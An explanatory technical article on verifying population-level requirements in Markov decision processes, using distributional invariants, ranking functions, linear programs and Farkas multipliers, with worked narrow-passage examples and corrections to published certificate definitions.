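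The algorithm would check every term up to the bound, which is exp(exp(10 H log H)), where H is the largest number in the description of the sequence. Even for H = 12, the bound has more than 10^129 digits. Bacik (2026), in *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences*, calls the algorithm impractical and notes that its correctness depends on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the algorithm could report "no zero" for a sequence that has one. Another approach, for sequences whose characteristic polynomial has no repeated roots, relies on conjectures only to guarantee that the algorithm stops, so any answer it gives is correct.

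Bacik and colleagues give a recurrence sequence of order 6, starting 12, 49, 374, 6003, 21520, 150773, for which nobody knows whether any term is zero. They have shown that it has at most one zero, which must lie beyond position 10^1000 if it exists. Checking remainders can't rule out a zero, because for every m ≥ 2 some term is divisible by m. A proof by invariant would need a set that contains the starting point, that the recurrence never leaves, and that contains no point where the term is zero, but no such set defined by polynomial inequalities exists. Vahanwala's construction turns the sequence into a Markov chain with seven states. Nobody knows whether the share in one of those states ever equals exactly 1/7, although it doesn't during the first 10^1000 steps.

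An engineer can usually avoid such a case by moving the threshold. If the question is whether the share ever equals 1/7 + 0.001, the limit differs from the target, so a finite calculation can give the answer. According to Bacik and colleagues, versions of these problems that allow for small perturbations are typically easier than the exact ones.

### Finding a policy with a deadline

Synthesis with a deadline can be written as a linear program, even though the policy is unknown. Suppose that the stream must be in T at step N and in H at all earlier steps, and that the policy may use different action probabilities π_t(a | s) at each step t. The direct formulation isn't linear, because the update of the distribution contains the products μ_t(s) · π_t(a | s), in which both factors are unknown.

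The remedy is to treat each product as a single unknown z_t(s, a), the share of the population that is in state s at time t and takes action a. Fu and Dubey call these numbers the occupation measure and write the next distribution as a fixed matrix times z_t. They use a linear program for the whole population as the standard baseline for their own method. For the reach-avoid requirement, the program has the unknowns z_t(s, a) ≥ 0 for t = 0, …, N − 1 and the constraints

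- Σ_a z_0(s, a) = μ_0(s) for every state s,
- Σ_a z_t(s′, a) = Σ_s Σ_a δ(s, a)(s′) · z_{t−1}(s, a) for every state s′ and t = 1, …, N − 1,
- μ_t ∈ H for t = 0, …, N − 1, and μ_N ∈ T.

The first line distributes the initial population over the actions. The second is the flow equation, which requires everyone who arrives in s′ to take some action there. In the third line, μ_t(s) stands for Σ_a z_t(s, a) when t < N, and μ_N(s′) for Σ_s Σ_a δ(s, a)(s′) · z_{N−1}(s, a). Since T and H are affine, all the constraints are linear. If some of the inequalities in T or H are strict, one adds a common margin to the strict ones and maximises it. The requirement is then satisfiable exactly when the maximum margin is positive.

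A solution gives the policy π_t(a | s) = z_t(s, a) / μ_t(s) wherever μ_t(s) is positive. Where μ_t(s) is zero, the policy can choose any action. For every policy, including one that remembers the whole past, the probabilities z_t(s, a) of being in s and taking a at time t satisfy the flow equations. So if the program has no solution, no policy meets the requirement at step N. Trying N = 0, 1, 2, ... in turn finds the earliest possible arrival.

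Summing z_t(s, a) over all t gives the visit totals y(s, a) of the single-run certificates. The program has separate variables for each step, so the cap on the passage becomes one inequality per step.

In the narrow passage, the only choice is how many agents go at each step. Let g_t = z_t(A, go) be the fraction that goes at step t. These agents are in X at step t + 1 and in G from step t + 2 on, so the cap requires g_t ≤ 0.1 for t = 0, …, N − 2, and the target requires g_0 + … + g_{N−2} ≥ 0.9. With N = 9, the sum has eight terms and is at most 0.8, so there is no solution. This proof adds up the eight caps, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that such a combination of constraints exists whenever a linear program has no solution. With N = 10, the sum has nine terms, so each must be exactly 0.1.

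| Step t | Share in A | Share that goes | Probability of "go" | Share in X | Share in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1/10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 | – | – | 0 | 0.9 |

Whether the last tenth goes at step 9 makes no difference, since it can't reach G in time. Up to that point, the stream is the same as under the distributionally memoryless policy that goes with probability 0.1/μ(A), but here the agents need to know only the time step.

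A policy with a clock can also meet some targets that no memoryless policy can. If the target is 100% in G instead of 90%, no memoryless policy that respects the cap ever reaches it, but the linear program has a solution at N = 11, in which the last tenth of the probability mass moves at step 9.

### Many possible starts

The existential version only requires making μ_0 an unknown too and adding the inequalities that define Init. If Init contains the distributions with an empty passage and at most half of the agents in G, the program has a solution at N = 5, which starts from (0.5, 0, 0.5) and sends four groups of 10% through the passage.

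The universal version has to cover infinitely many starts, but for a given policy it is often enough to check the vertices of Init. This works when Init is a polytope, so that each start is a weighted average of finitely many vertices, and the action probabilities depend only on the state and the time. The update is then linear, so the stream from a weighted average of starts is the same weighted average of their streams. Since T and H are convex, each contains all weighted averages of its own members. So if the streams from all vertices are in H before step N and in T at step N, the same holds for every start in Init.

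In the narrow passage example, Init is the line segment between (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). Under the ten-step plan, G holds 90% at step 10 from the first endpoint and 95% from the second, and the passage never holds more than 10%. Two short calculations, one from each endpoint, therefore prove the universal version.

All vertices must reach the target at the same step N. In the example with the swapping states L and R, a target of 90% in R is met at step 0 if all the probability starts in R and at step 1 if it all starts in L, but never if it starts evenly split between them.

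To find a policy, we can solve the linear program at each vertex v_i with the same N to get a solution z^i. For an initial distribution Σ_i λ_i v_i, the combination Σ_i λ_i z^i satisfies every constraint because the constraints are linear. The resulting action probabilities depend on the weights λ_i, so the operator must know the initial distribution before choosing the policy.

If a single policy has to work from every initial distribution in Init, each agent can remember the state in which it began. The unknowns are then z_t(s0, s, a), the fraction of the agents from s0 that are in s at time t and take action a. The flow equations hold separately for each s0. The conditions on T and H weight the groups by their initial shares and need to hold only at the vertices of Init. This is still one linear program, but the number of variables is multiplied by the number of states.

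The number of vertices can be a problem. If an MDP has 20 states and each initially holds between 2.5% and 7.5% of the population, Init has 184,756 vertices. One can check a given policy without listing them by solving one small linear program per inequality and step to maximise the inequality's violation over Init.

### What this leaves for certificates

For one initial distribution and one given policy, a distributional reach-avoid certificate can't prove anything that forward calculation couldn't eventually establish. If the requirement holds, the list of distributions up to the first one that reaches the target is already a finite proof. If the distributions never reach the target, a certificate doesn't help either, because it can only prove success. Certificates are useful when the list would be too long or when one list isn't enough. This comparison follows from the definitions, not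 from published experiments.

Direct calculations and linear programs get longer as the arrival time grows. If the passage were capped at one agent in a million instead of one in ten, the fastest plan would take 900,001 steps, and the linear program for an MDP with three states would have about 3.6 million variables. A certificate's conditions concern a single step from an arbitrary distribution in the invariant, so their number doesn't depend on the arrival time.

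The linear program also produces a different rule for every step, so everyone must agree on the time. In the ten-step plan, the probability of "go" rises from 1/10 to 1/2. If an operator's clock wrongly shows 8 at the start, half of the population enters the passage at once. A memoryless policy avoids this error because it doesn't depend on the time, but requiring the same action probabilities at every step brings back the products that the variables z_t(s, a) removed. With one probability p for all steps, the share in G at step N is 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1), a polynomial of degree N − 1 in p, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

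The method with vertices also fails if different starts need different arrival times. Suppose the example with the swapping states requires only 40% in R, and Init contains all distributions. Every start meets the requirement at step 0 or step 1. But R is empty at every even step if the population starts entirely in L, and at every odd step if it starts entirely in R, so no single N works for all starts. One could split Init into a part that arrives at step 0 and a part that arrives at step 1, but in larger systems how to choose the parts may be unclear. A ranking function doesn't need a common arrival time, since it may start at a different value for each initial distribution.

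## What is in a distributional reach-avoid certificate, and why is it a proof?

A distributional reach-avoid certificate is a pair (R, I). The distributional ranking function R assigns a number to every distribution, and the distributional invariant I is a set of distributions. The pair must meet five conditions.

Fix an MDP, a target set T, a safe set H, an initial distribution μ0 and a distributionally memoryless policy π. Under such a policy every distribution μ has exactly one successor, M^π(μ). The conditions, which Akshay and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper, are:

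1. Start: μ0 is in I.
2. Closure: if μ is in I and not in T, then M^π(μ) is in I.
3. Safety: every distribution in I is in H.
4. Nonnegativity: R(μ) ≥ 0 for every μ in I.
5. Decrease: if μ is in I and not in T, then R(μ) ≥ R(M^π(μ)) + 1.

The start condition requires I to contain all of Init in the universal version and at least one distribution from Init in the existential version. The definition doesn't cover a policy whose choices depend on the time step, such as the ten-step plan for the narrow passage, because the successor of a distribution then depends on the time step as well.

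### Invariants and ranking functions in programs

Both parts of the certificate come from proofs about computer programs. A program can divide x by y, both nonnegative integers, by repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2, and the program stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2.

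The equation x = r + y·q holds before the loop, and each pass through the loop preserves it, so it holds when the loop ends. Such a statement is called a loop invariant. Tony Hoare proved this program correct in the 1969 article that founded Hoare's logic, a system of rules for reasoning about programs. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces its history.

The invariant doesn't prove that the program stops, because if y = 0, the equation stays true and the loop runs forever. If y is at least 1, the loop must end because r is a ranking function, meaning it falls by at least 1 in every pass and never becomes negative.

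Alan Turing had described both ingredients in a talk in Cambridge in 1949, using a program that computes factorials by repeated addition. Apt and Olderog quote his proposal that the programmer should supply assertions that can be checked one by one, and "a quantity which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a formal method for flowcharts and credited the ideas to Perlis and Gorn. He pointed out that the method proves termination, a property of the whole program, by local arguments about single commands.

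A distributional reach-avoid requirement also describes a loop: while μ is not in T, replace μ with M^π(μ). The requirement holds if the loop ends and μ is in H at the start of every pass. The loop's only variable is the distribution μ, and each update is deterministic, so the methods for ordinary programs apply.

### Why the five conditions prove the requirement

Suppose that (R, I) meets the conditions, and that the first k distributions μ0, …, μ_{k−1} are all outside T.

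Then μ0, …, μ_k are all in I. The start condition puts μ0 in I, and by closure, if a distribution is in I but not in T, the next one is also in I.

Each of these k steps lowers R by at least 1 by the decrease condition, so R(μ_k) ≤ R(μ0) − k. R(μ_k) ≥ 0 by nonnegativity, so k ≤ R(μ0).

So the stream cannot stay outside T for more than R(μ0) steps. Let N be the first step with μ_N in T. All the earlier distributions μ0, …, μ_{N−1} are in I, and by the safety condition they are in H, so the stream meets the requirement.

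The proof also gives a deadline, since N is at most R(μ0).

### A certificate for the narrow passage

In the narrow passage with a "go" probability of 0.1, one step takes the distribution (a, x, g) to (0.9a, 0.1a, g + x). A certificate for reaching g ≥ 0.9 with x ≤ 0.1 until then is

I = {μ : μ(X) ≤ 0.1} and R(μ) = 110 μ(A) + 10 μ(X).

- Start: the passage is empty in (1, 0, 0), so μ0 is in I.
- Closure: the new share in X is 0.1a. Since a is at most 1, this is at most 0.1, whatever the distribution was before.
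- Safety: I and H are the same set.
- Nonnegativity: R is a sum of nonnegative terms.
- Decrease: after one step, R is 110 · 0.9a + 10 · 0.1a = 100a. It was 110a + 10x before, so it has fallen by 10(a + x). Outside T, g is below 0.9, so a + x is above 0.1 and the fall is more than 1.

An agent in X needs one more step to reach G, and an agent in A needs 11 on average, ten to leave A and one to cross. R is ten times the population's average remaining travel time, which is where the numbers 110 and 10 come from. In every step, each agent not yet in G uses up one step of its travel time, so the average falls by the share of agents outside G. The factor 10 makes R fall by more than 1 per step as long as more than a tenth of the agents are outside G.

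| Step t | Share in G | R(μ_t) | Fall in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 90 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 38.7 | 3.9 |
| 22 | 0.891 | 10.9 | 1.09 |
| 23 | 0.902 | 9.8 | 0.98 |

At step 23 the fall drops below 1, but the stream is then in T, where the decrease condition no longer applies.

The certificate guarantees arrival within 110 steps, although the stream needs only 23. The bound is loose because R is affine. To fall by 1 just before the target, when few agents are still moving, R has to fall by 10 at the start. A curved function gives a tighter bound. Let V = 110 μ(A) + 10 μ(X), and let R be 0 on T and max(1, 1 + log_{1.1}(V/10)) elsewhere. Each step divides V by at least 1.1, and V is above 10 whenever the stream is still outside T after a step, so this R also falls by at least 1. Now R(μ0) is about 26.2, which guarantees arrival by step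 26. The methods of Akshay and colleagues look for affine functions because solvers can handle them, so one shouldn't read R(μ0) as an estimate of the arrival time.

R must decrease by at least some fixed positive amount, which we can rescale to 1. If the target were 100% in G, which this policy never reaches, the affine R would still decrease at every step, but by shrinking amounts.

Since I contains every distribution with at most 10% in the passage, the same pair is a universal certificate for all these distributions. It covers the set Init from the earlier example, in which up to half of the agents start in G. For the start (0.5, 0, 0.5), the bound is R = 55.

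Under the faster policy, agents leave A with probability 0.1/μ(A), or with probability 1 once μ(A) is at most 0.1. Its certificate has the same I, and R(μ) = 20 μ(A) + 10 μ(X). If μ(A) is at least 0.1, exactly a tenth of the population leaves A, and R falls by 1 + 10 μ(X). If μ(A) is smaller, everybody leaves A and R falls by 10(μ(A) + μ(X)), which is more than 1 outside T. The certificate guarantees that the population reaches T within 20 steps, and it actually does so in 10.

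### When the safe set is not closed

The invariant of the narrow passage could be H itself, but H often cannot be the invariant. In the muddy passage, where a fifth of the agents in X get stuck at each step, a "go" probability of 0.1 breaks the cap, so no certificate exists.

When the probability is set to 0.09, the policy is correct. The share of agents in the passage peaks at 9.99% at step 2, and the stream reaches the target at step 26. But H is not closed, because (0.9, 0.1, 0) leads to a share of 0.081 + 0.02 = 0.101 in the passage. Although the stream never visits this distribution, the closure condition applies to every member of I outside T, reachable or not.

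The remedy is to shrink I with a second inequality:

μ(X) ≤ 0.1 and 0.09 μ(A) + 0.2 μ(X) ≤ 0.1.

The left side of the new inequality is the share that will be in the passage one step later, so the first inequality still holds after a step. The second does too, because applying the policy and collecting terms turns its left side into 0.0999 μ(A) + 0.04 μ(X), which is at most 0.0999 since the shares add up to at most 1. The start (1, 0, 0) satisfies both inequalities. With R(μ) = 124 μ(A) + 12.5 μ(X), again roughly ten times the average remaining travel time, all five conditions hold.

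So a failed check may mean only that I is too large, and most of the work in finding a certificate is choosing a suitable I.

### Every correct policy has a certificate, with one exception

If a distributionally memoryless policy meets the requirement from μ0, one can write down a certificate directly. Let N be the first step at which the stream is in T, and let I = {μ0, μ1, …, μ_N} and R(μ_i) = N − i, the number of steps left. These distributions are all different, because a repeat would put the stream in a cycle that never reaches T. R is therefore well defined, and it falls by 1 per step. For the universal version, I is the union of these finite streams over all starts in Init, and R(μ) is the number of steps left from μ. Two streams that meet in μ continue identically from there, so R(μ) is the same for both.

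Floyd had already noted that the most obvious ranking function for a program is the number of steps until it stops, or an upper bound on that number. In the narrow passage, this construction gives a set of 24 distributions and a countdown from 23, which only restates the direct calculation. The theorem therefore doesn't help with finding a certificate.

A proof rule of this type can be sound without being complete. *Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) uses ranking functions to prove that a player can force a game into a target set. The soundness argument is the same, but an example in the paper shows that the rule is not complete.

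Akshay and colleagues state that distributional certificates are complete for every T and H, which is slightly too strong. The requirement constrains only the distributions before the stream reaches T, but the safety condition requires all of I, including μ_N, to be inside H. Their proof assumes that μ_N is in H, which the requirement doesn't guarantee.

Suppose the target in the narrow passage requires only 80% of the population to be in G, and the population starts at (0, 0.2, 0.8). The start is in T, so the requirement holds at step 0. But the start condition requires (0, 0.2, 0.8) to be in I, and the safety condition then requires it to be in H. It isn't in H, so no certificate exists.

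The same can happen when the distribution reaches the target. With a target of 40% in G and a "go" probability of 0.2, the start (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) is safe, and its successor (0.48, 0.12, 0.4) is in T but not in H. The policy meets the requirement at step 1, but again there is no certificate.

To repair this, one can either assume that T is a subset of H or weaken the safety condition to require only that the part of I outside T lie in H. The soundness proof still holds unchanged because it uses the safety condition only for μ0, …, μ_{N−1}. The construction with the finite stream now works in every case. The weaker condition is no harder to handle than the decrease condition, which already concerns only the part of I outside T.

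The error doesn't affect the soundness of certificates, so any certificate that is valid under the original definition is still a proof. It doesn't affect the standard swarm example either. When at least 90% of the agents are in the goal, at most 10% can be in the restricted area, so T is a subset of H.

### Staying safe forever

Proving that the stream stays in H forever requires no ranking function. In their 2023 paper, Akshay and colleagues use only an inductive distributional invariant, a set I that contains μ0, lies in H, and is closed under the policy. Because there is no target to reach, closure must hold at every distribution in I. By induction, every distribution in the stream is then in I, and therefore in H. Conversely, if the stream stays in H forever, the set of all its distributions is such an invariant, so the certificate is complete as well as sound.

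Their example has three states. Agents in A can stay or move to B, agents in B move to C, and half of those in C move to A while the rest stay. The population starts evenly spread across the states, and C must always hold at least a quarter of it. If all agents in A move to B, one step changes the shares (a, b, c) to (c/2, a, b + c/2).

H is not closed, since (3/4, 0, 1/4) leads to only 1/8 in C. The invariant also needs a ≤ c. This inequality still holds after a step because c/2 ≤ b + c/2. It also keeps the share in C at 1/4 or more, because a ≤ c implies a ≤ 1/2, so the new share is b + c/2 ≥ (b + c)/2 = (1 − a)/2 ≥ 1/4.

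If the operator can choose the initial distribution, an invariant containing a single distribution may be enough. One example is the set containing only (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), because this distribution is its own successor.

Zilken, Batz and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, took the idea back to programs by proving that the invariants of a probabilistic loop are the distributional invariants of a Markov chain in which each step is one pass through the loop. One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, which tosses the coin twice, outputs the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. If the coin shows 0 with probability 0.4, each round outputs 0 with probability 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24 and outputs 1 with the same probability. The probabilities of having output 0 and of having output 1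 both start at zero, and every round adds the same amount to each, so their equality is an inductive invariant.

After any finite number of rounds, the program is still running with some positive probability. The output distribution assigns probability one half to each outcome only in the limit, so no ranking function on distributions could prove that it reaches this target. Zilken and colleagues instead show that the invariant also holds in the limit, and combine this with the fact that the program stops with probability 1.

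### Requirements that recur

In their 2025 paper, Akshay and colleagues extended the certificates to all omega-regular requirements, which are those that a Büchi automaton can check.

A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states, some of which are accepting. At each step it reads which inequalities from a fixed list the current distribution satisfies, then moves to its next state. It may have several possible moves. It accepts a stream if some choice of moves visits accepting states infinitely often.

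An automaton with two states suffices for "μ(B) ≥ 0.249 infinitely often". It stays in q0 while μ(B) is below 0.249. When the inequality holds, it moves to the accepting state q1, and one step later it returns to q0.

The certificate is defined on the product of the automaton and the stream, whose states are pairs (q, μ). One step of the product applies the policy to μ and moves q according to the inequalities that μ satisfies. The certificate consists of a set I of pairs and a Büchi ranking function C, which gives each pair a number. The initial pair must be in I and have C ≥ 0. From every pair that meets these two conditions, at least one of the automaton's moves must lead to a pair that also meets them. If q is not accepting, C must also fall by at least 1 in that move.

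From a non-accepting pair, the product must therefore reach an accepting state within C steps. When it leaves an accepting state, C can take any nonnegative value, and the product must again reach an accepting state within that many steps, so it visits accepting states infinitely often.

The program that Akshay and colleagues wrote found the following function for the three-state example, with the same policy:

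C(q0, μ) = 1 + 250 μ(A) + 750 μ(C),
C(q1, μ) = 1.25 − 1.25 μ(C).

While the automaton waits in q0, C falls by 250 − 1000 μ(B) per step, which is more than 1 exactly when μ(B) is below 0.249. When μ(B) reaches 0.249, the automaton moves to q1, and C again falls by at least 1. If (a, b, c) are the shares before the move, this requires 250a + 750c ≥ 1.25(1 − b − c/2), which holds because the left side is at least 250(1 − b). In q1, C is never negative. Leaving q1 raises C to at least 1, which the definition allows. The inequalities in the computed I hold for every distribution, so the certificate proves the requirement from every possible start.

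Reach-avoidance and safety are special cases. For reach-avoidance, the automaton stays in q0 as long as the distribution is in H but not in T. It moves permanently to an accepting state once the distribution is in T, and to a dead end if the distribution is in neither set. For the narrow passage, C can be 1 + 110 μ(A) + 10 μ(X) in q0 and 0 in the accepting state. This version has no gap, because the automaton never checks H for a distribution that is in T. For safety, the automaton stays in an accepting state as long as the distribution is in H. C never needs to decrease, so only the invariant matters.

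*Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues, 2024) introduced Büchi ranking functions to prove statements about the runs of programs over real numbers. When all runs of a program must satisfy the requirement, the paper's method is complete only for requirements that a deterministic automaton, one without a choice of moves, can check. Distributional certificates avoid this restriction because a fixed policy produces only one stream of distributions from each starting distribution. The only choices left are the automaton's moves, and one sequence of moves that accepts the stream is enough.

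The published completeness proof needs a small correction here. To build C, Akshay and colleagues number the automaton's states and, from each pair, follow the lowest-numbered move that lies on some accepting path. This can go wrong if the automaton may stay in q0 even when μ(B) ≥ 0.249. Staying always lies on an accepting path, since the automaton can still move to q1 later, so the rule may choose to stay forever. The proof works if the rule instead chooses, among the moves on accepting paths, the one that leads to an accepting state in the fewest steps. C is then that number of steps.

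If any policy meets a reach-avoid or safety requirement, a distributionally memoryless one does too, but this can fail for omega-regular requirements. Suppose agents in a hub can go to L or to R, and everyone returns to the hub one step later. The requirement is that all agents are in L infinitely often and all are in R infinitely often. An operator can meet it by sending everyone to L and R alternately. But a distributionally memoryless policy must split the agents in the same proportions every time, because the distribution is the same whenever everyone is back in the hub. At least one of the two places therefore never receives the whole population.

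## How is a certificate found for a policy that is already given?

The certificates for the narrow and muddy passages came from insights into those examples, such as an agent's average travel time. We don't have such insights ready for a grid with dozens of cells, so the method in the 2024 paper by Akshay and colleagues searches for unknown numbers instead. It needs a memoryless policy, because one step is then a linear map with known coefficients.

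### Templates

The user first fixes the shape of the answer. For an MDP with states s1, …, sn, the ranking function has the form

R(μ) = r0 + r1 · μ(s1) + … + rn · μ(sn),

and the invariant I consists of the distributions that satisfy N_I inequalities of the form

b0 + b1 · μ(s1) + … + bn · μ(sn) ≥ 0,

each with its own coefficients. A formula like this, with a fixed shape and unknown coefficients, is a template. The number N_I is the template size, and the user has to choose it before the search starts.

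With these templates, closure, safety, nonnegativity and decrease can all be written in the form "for all numbers x1, …, xn, if certain affine inequalities hold, then another one holds". The premises always include that x = (x1, …, xn) is a distribution (no entry is negative and the entries sum to 1) and that x lies in I. The decrease condition has the extra premise that x lies outside T, and its conclusion is R(x) − R(next x) − 1 ≥ 0.

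A distribution is outside T if it violates at least one of T's inequalities. If T has two inequalities, the decrease condition splits into two implications, one for each inequality. Violating μ(G) ≥ 0.9 means that 0.9 − μ(G) > 0, so the implications can have strict premises even when the user wrote only non-strict inequalities.

The unknown coefficients have to work for infinitely many distributions. Formulas that begin "there are coefficients such that for all distributions" are hard to solve, so the method removes the "for all" before it calls a solver.

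### Replacing "for all" with multipliers

The tool for this is Farkas' lemma, in a version for implications. Suppose that f1, …, fk and h are affine expressions and that at least one point satisfies all the premises f1 ≥ 0, …, fk ≥ 0. Then h ≥ 0 follows from the premises exactly when there are nonnegative numbers y0, …, yk with

h = y0 + y1 · f1 + … + yk · fk.

The coefficients on both sides must match. The numbers y are the Farkas multipliers. If they exist, the implication holds, since a sum of nonnegative terms is nonnegative. Farkas' lemma states that such multipliers exist for every valid implication of this kind. It still applies if some premises are strict, provided that some point satisfies them all, because an affine expression that is nonnegative wherever f > 0 is also nonnegative on the boundary, where f = 0.

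In the narrow passage with a "go" probability of 0.1, let a, x and g be the shares in A, X and G. The certificate was I = {x ≤ 0.1} and R = 110a + 10x. R falls by 10(a + x) in a step, so the decrease condition requires 10(a + x) − 1 ≥ 0 outside T. Since the shares sum to 1, being outside T means a + x − 0.1 > 0. The expression 10(a + x) − 1 equals 10(a + x − 0.1), so a multiplier of 10 on the premise a + x − 0.1 > 0 proves the condition.

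For closure, the next share in the passage is 0.1a, and the conclusion is 0.1 − 0.1a ≥ 0. The left side equals 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1x + 0.1g.

| Condition | What must be nonnegative | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 − 0 | a positive number |
| Closure | 0.1 − 0.1a | 0.1 · x + 0.1 · g |
| Safety | 0.1 − x | 1 · (0.1 − x) |
| Nonnegativity | 110a + 10x | 110 · a + 10 · x |
| Decrease | 10(a + x) − 1 | 10 · (a + x − 0.1) |

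The table implicitly uses the fact that the shares sum to 1. In the formal version, this equation becomes two inequalities, "at most 1" and "at least 1", each with its own multiplier.

When R and I are unknown, the algorithm introduces a separate set of unknown multipliers for each implication. It then writes one equation for the coefficient of each state and one for the constant. In the resulting equations and inequalities, every variable is a number to find. The algorithm passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula, here one over the real numbers.

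For a given policy on a five-by-four grid with 15 reachable states, and with one inequality in each of I, T and H, the list has 112 unknowns, made up of 16 coefficients of R, 16 coefficients of I and 80 multipliers. It has 65 equations, 16 for each of the four implications and one for the start.

Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *PolyQEnt*, tested how much it helps to remove the "for all" before calling an SMT solver. Their program does this with Farkas' lemma or one of two related theorems for polynomials. On 335 C programs from a termination competition, it proved that 154 terminate. The solvers Z3 and CVC5, working directly on the formulas with "for all", proved 103 and 9. On 17 randomised programs, their program solved 13, and neither solver solved any directly. None of these benchmarks is an MDP, but the formulas have the same form.

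### Checking a certificate, finding R, and finding both

If R, I and the policy are all known, the only unknowns are the multipliers, and they appear linearly. Checking a certificate therefore means solving one small linear program per implication. If the certificate comes with the multipliers, the checker needs no solver. It only multiplies, adds and compares fractions, as in the table above.

The same check can work for some policies that are not memoryless. For example, under the faster policy for the narrow passage, the step is affine on each side of a = 0.1, so each condition splits into two cases. With R = 20a + 10x, the decrease in R minus the required 1 is 10x in one case and 10(a + x − 0.1) in the other.

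Finding R for a fixed I is also linear. The unknown coefficients of R meet only known transition probabilities, and the multipliers meet only the known coefficients of I. One can even ask for the R with the smallest starting value, which gives the earliest guaranteed arrival. For the narrow passage with I = {x ≤ 0.1}, that value is 110. To see why, take an affine R with coefficients r_A, r_X and r_G. Its fall in one step is

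0.1(r_A − r_X) · a + (r_X − r_G) · x.

This must be at least 1 for distributions in I just outside T. Near (0.1, 0, 0.9), that requires r_A − r_X ≥ 100, and near (0, 0.1, 0.9), it requires r_X − r_G ≥ 10. R is therefore at least 110 higher when everyone is in A than when everyone is in G. Since R cannot be negative when everyone is in G, it is at least 110 when everyone is in A, so no affine R can give a bound below 110 steps with this invariant.

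Finding R and I together is harder. In the closure condition for the narrow passage with a single unknown inequality, the equation for the coefficient of a reads

0.9 · b_A + 0.1 · b_X = y · b_A + z_A + w,

where y is the multiplier of the invariant, z_A that of the premise a ≥ 0, and w that of the equation for the sum. The product y · b_A has two unknown factors, so the problem is quadratic even though the policy is known.

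With one inequality in each of I, T and H, only four multipliers are multiplied by an unknown coefficient of I, one in each implication. If those four multipliers were fixed, the rest would be a linear program. PolyQEnt uses a similar heuristic. It first sets some of the multipliers to zero, and if the solver reports a contradiction, it lets the ones involved vary and tries again.

A solver can return any solution that satisfies the constraints, including one with a very loose bound on the arrival time. Akshay and colleagues print a complete solution for the five-by-four grid, in a version where the solver had to find the policy as well. The starting value of R is about 3 × 10^16, so the certificate guarantees arrival only within roughly that many steps. It is still a valid proof of arrival, and its numbers are exact fractions that can be checked by hand. For instance, the equation for the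 constants in the safety condition comes down to 1/10 + 397/80 + 42111/16 = 2637. Keeping the computed I and policy and solving the linear program for R again would give the best deadline that this invariant allows.

### The constraints as printed

The algorithm in the 2024 paper differs from the definition of a certificate in a few places, which matter to anyone who implements it.

As printed, the closure constraint requires every distribution in I to have its successor in I, including those that have already reached the target T. This is sound, because an invariant that satisfies this stricter constraint also satisfies the condition in the definition. But it forces the stream to stay in H forever, which is not part of the requirement.

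Suppose that waiting agents enter the narrow passage X with probability 0.05 per step, that agents in G return to X with probability 0.15 per step, and that the target T requires only 40% of agents to be in G. The stream reaches T at step 13, with about 8% of agents in the passage. Returning agents push that share above the 10% limit at step 22, but the policy still meets the requirement because the stream has already reached T. Let a, x and g be the shares of agents waiting, in the passage and in G. Then I = {x ≤ 0.1} with R = 40a is a certificate under the definition. Outside T, the next share in the passage is at most 0.05 + 0.1g, which is below 0.09, and a is above 0.5, so R falls by 2a > 1. No certificate satisfies the printed constraint, because the invariant would have to contain the whole stream, including the unsafe distribution at step 22.

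The query that Akshay and colleagues print for the grid includes the exception as an extra multiplier for the premise "outside T". In their solution this multiplier is zero, so their invariant happens to be closed inside T too. The query also requires R ≥ 0 only outside T, which is enough for the proof but adds one step to the deadline.

The printed decrease constraint, R(x) ≥ R(next x) − 1, has a sign error, because the definition and the query both have + 1. A constant function satisfies the printed version, so satisfying it proves nothing.

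### Unit, universal and existential starts

For a single known initial distribution μ0, the start condition is N_I linear inequalities in the coefficients of I, with no universal quantifier.

In the universal version, the condition that I contains all of Init is another implication, and Farkas' lemma removes its "for all" in the same way. The premises are the inequalities of Init, whose coefficients are known, so this part stays linear. In the earlier example of Init, the passage is always empty at the start, so the premises include −x ≥ 0. The identity 0.1 − x = 0.1 + 1 · (−x) then proves that all of Init lies in {x ≤ 0.1}.

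In the existential version, the initial distribution is also unknown. The algorithm adds a variable for each state's initial probability and requires these variables to form a distribution that lies in both Init and I. Even the start condition is then quadratic, because it multiplies the initial probabilities by the invariant's coefficients. The printed algorithm has another error here, since it still requires all of Init to lie in I, as in the universal version. With a "go" probability of 0.2, only the initial distribution (0.5, 0, 0.5) works, so a program that followed the printed algorithm would find no certificate.

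With the condition corrected, the search succeeds for p = 0.2, but only with templates of size 2 or more. It finds the certificate I = {x ≤ 0.1, a ≤ 0.5} with R = 60a + 10x. One inequality is not enough. The first step leads from the start to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5), where the passage is exactly at its cap. A single linear inequality that keeps this point and excludes every distribution above the cap must have the cap as its boundary. Then I equals H, which contains (1, 0, 0), and from there 20% of the agents enter the passage in the next step, which exceeds the 10% cap.

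### What the algorithm guarantees

Akshay and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, relatively complete and in PSPACE.

The algorithm is sound, meaning that any certificate it returns is correct. This follows from the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, so it doesn't depend on how the solver found its solution.

Relative completeness means that if the given policy has an affine certificate, the algorithm finds one at some template size, such as the number of inequalities in the existing certificate's I. The guarantee assumes that the solver always finishes, and the user doesn't know the right size in advance. One inequality was enough for all the benchmarks in the paper.

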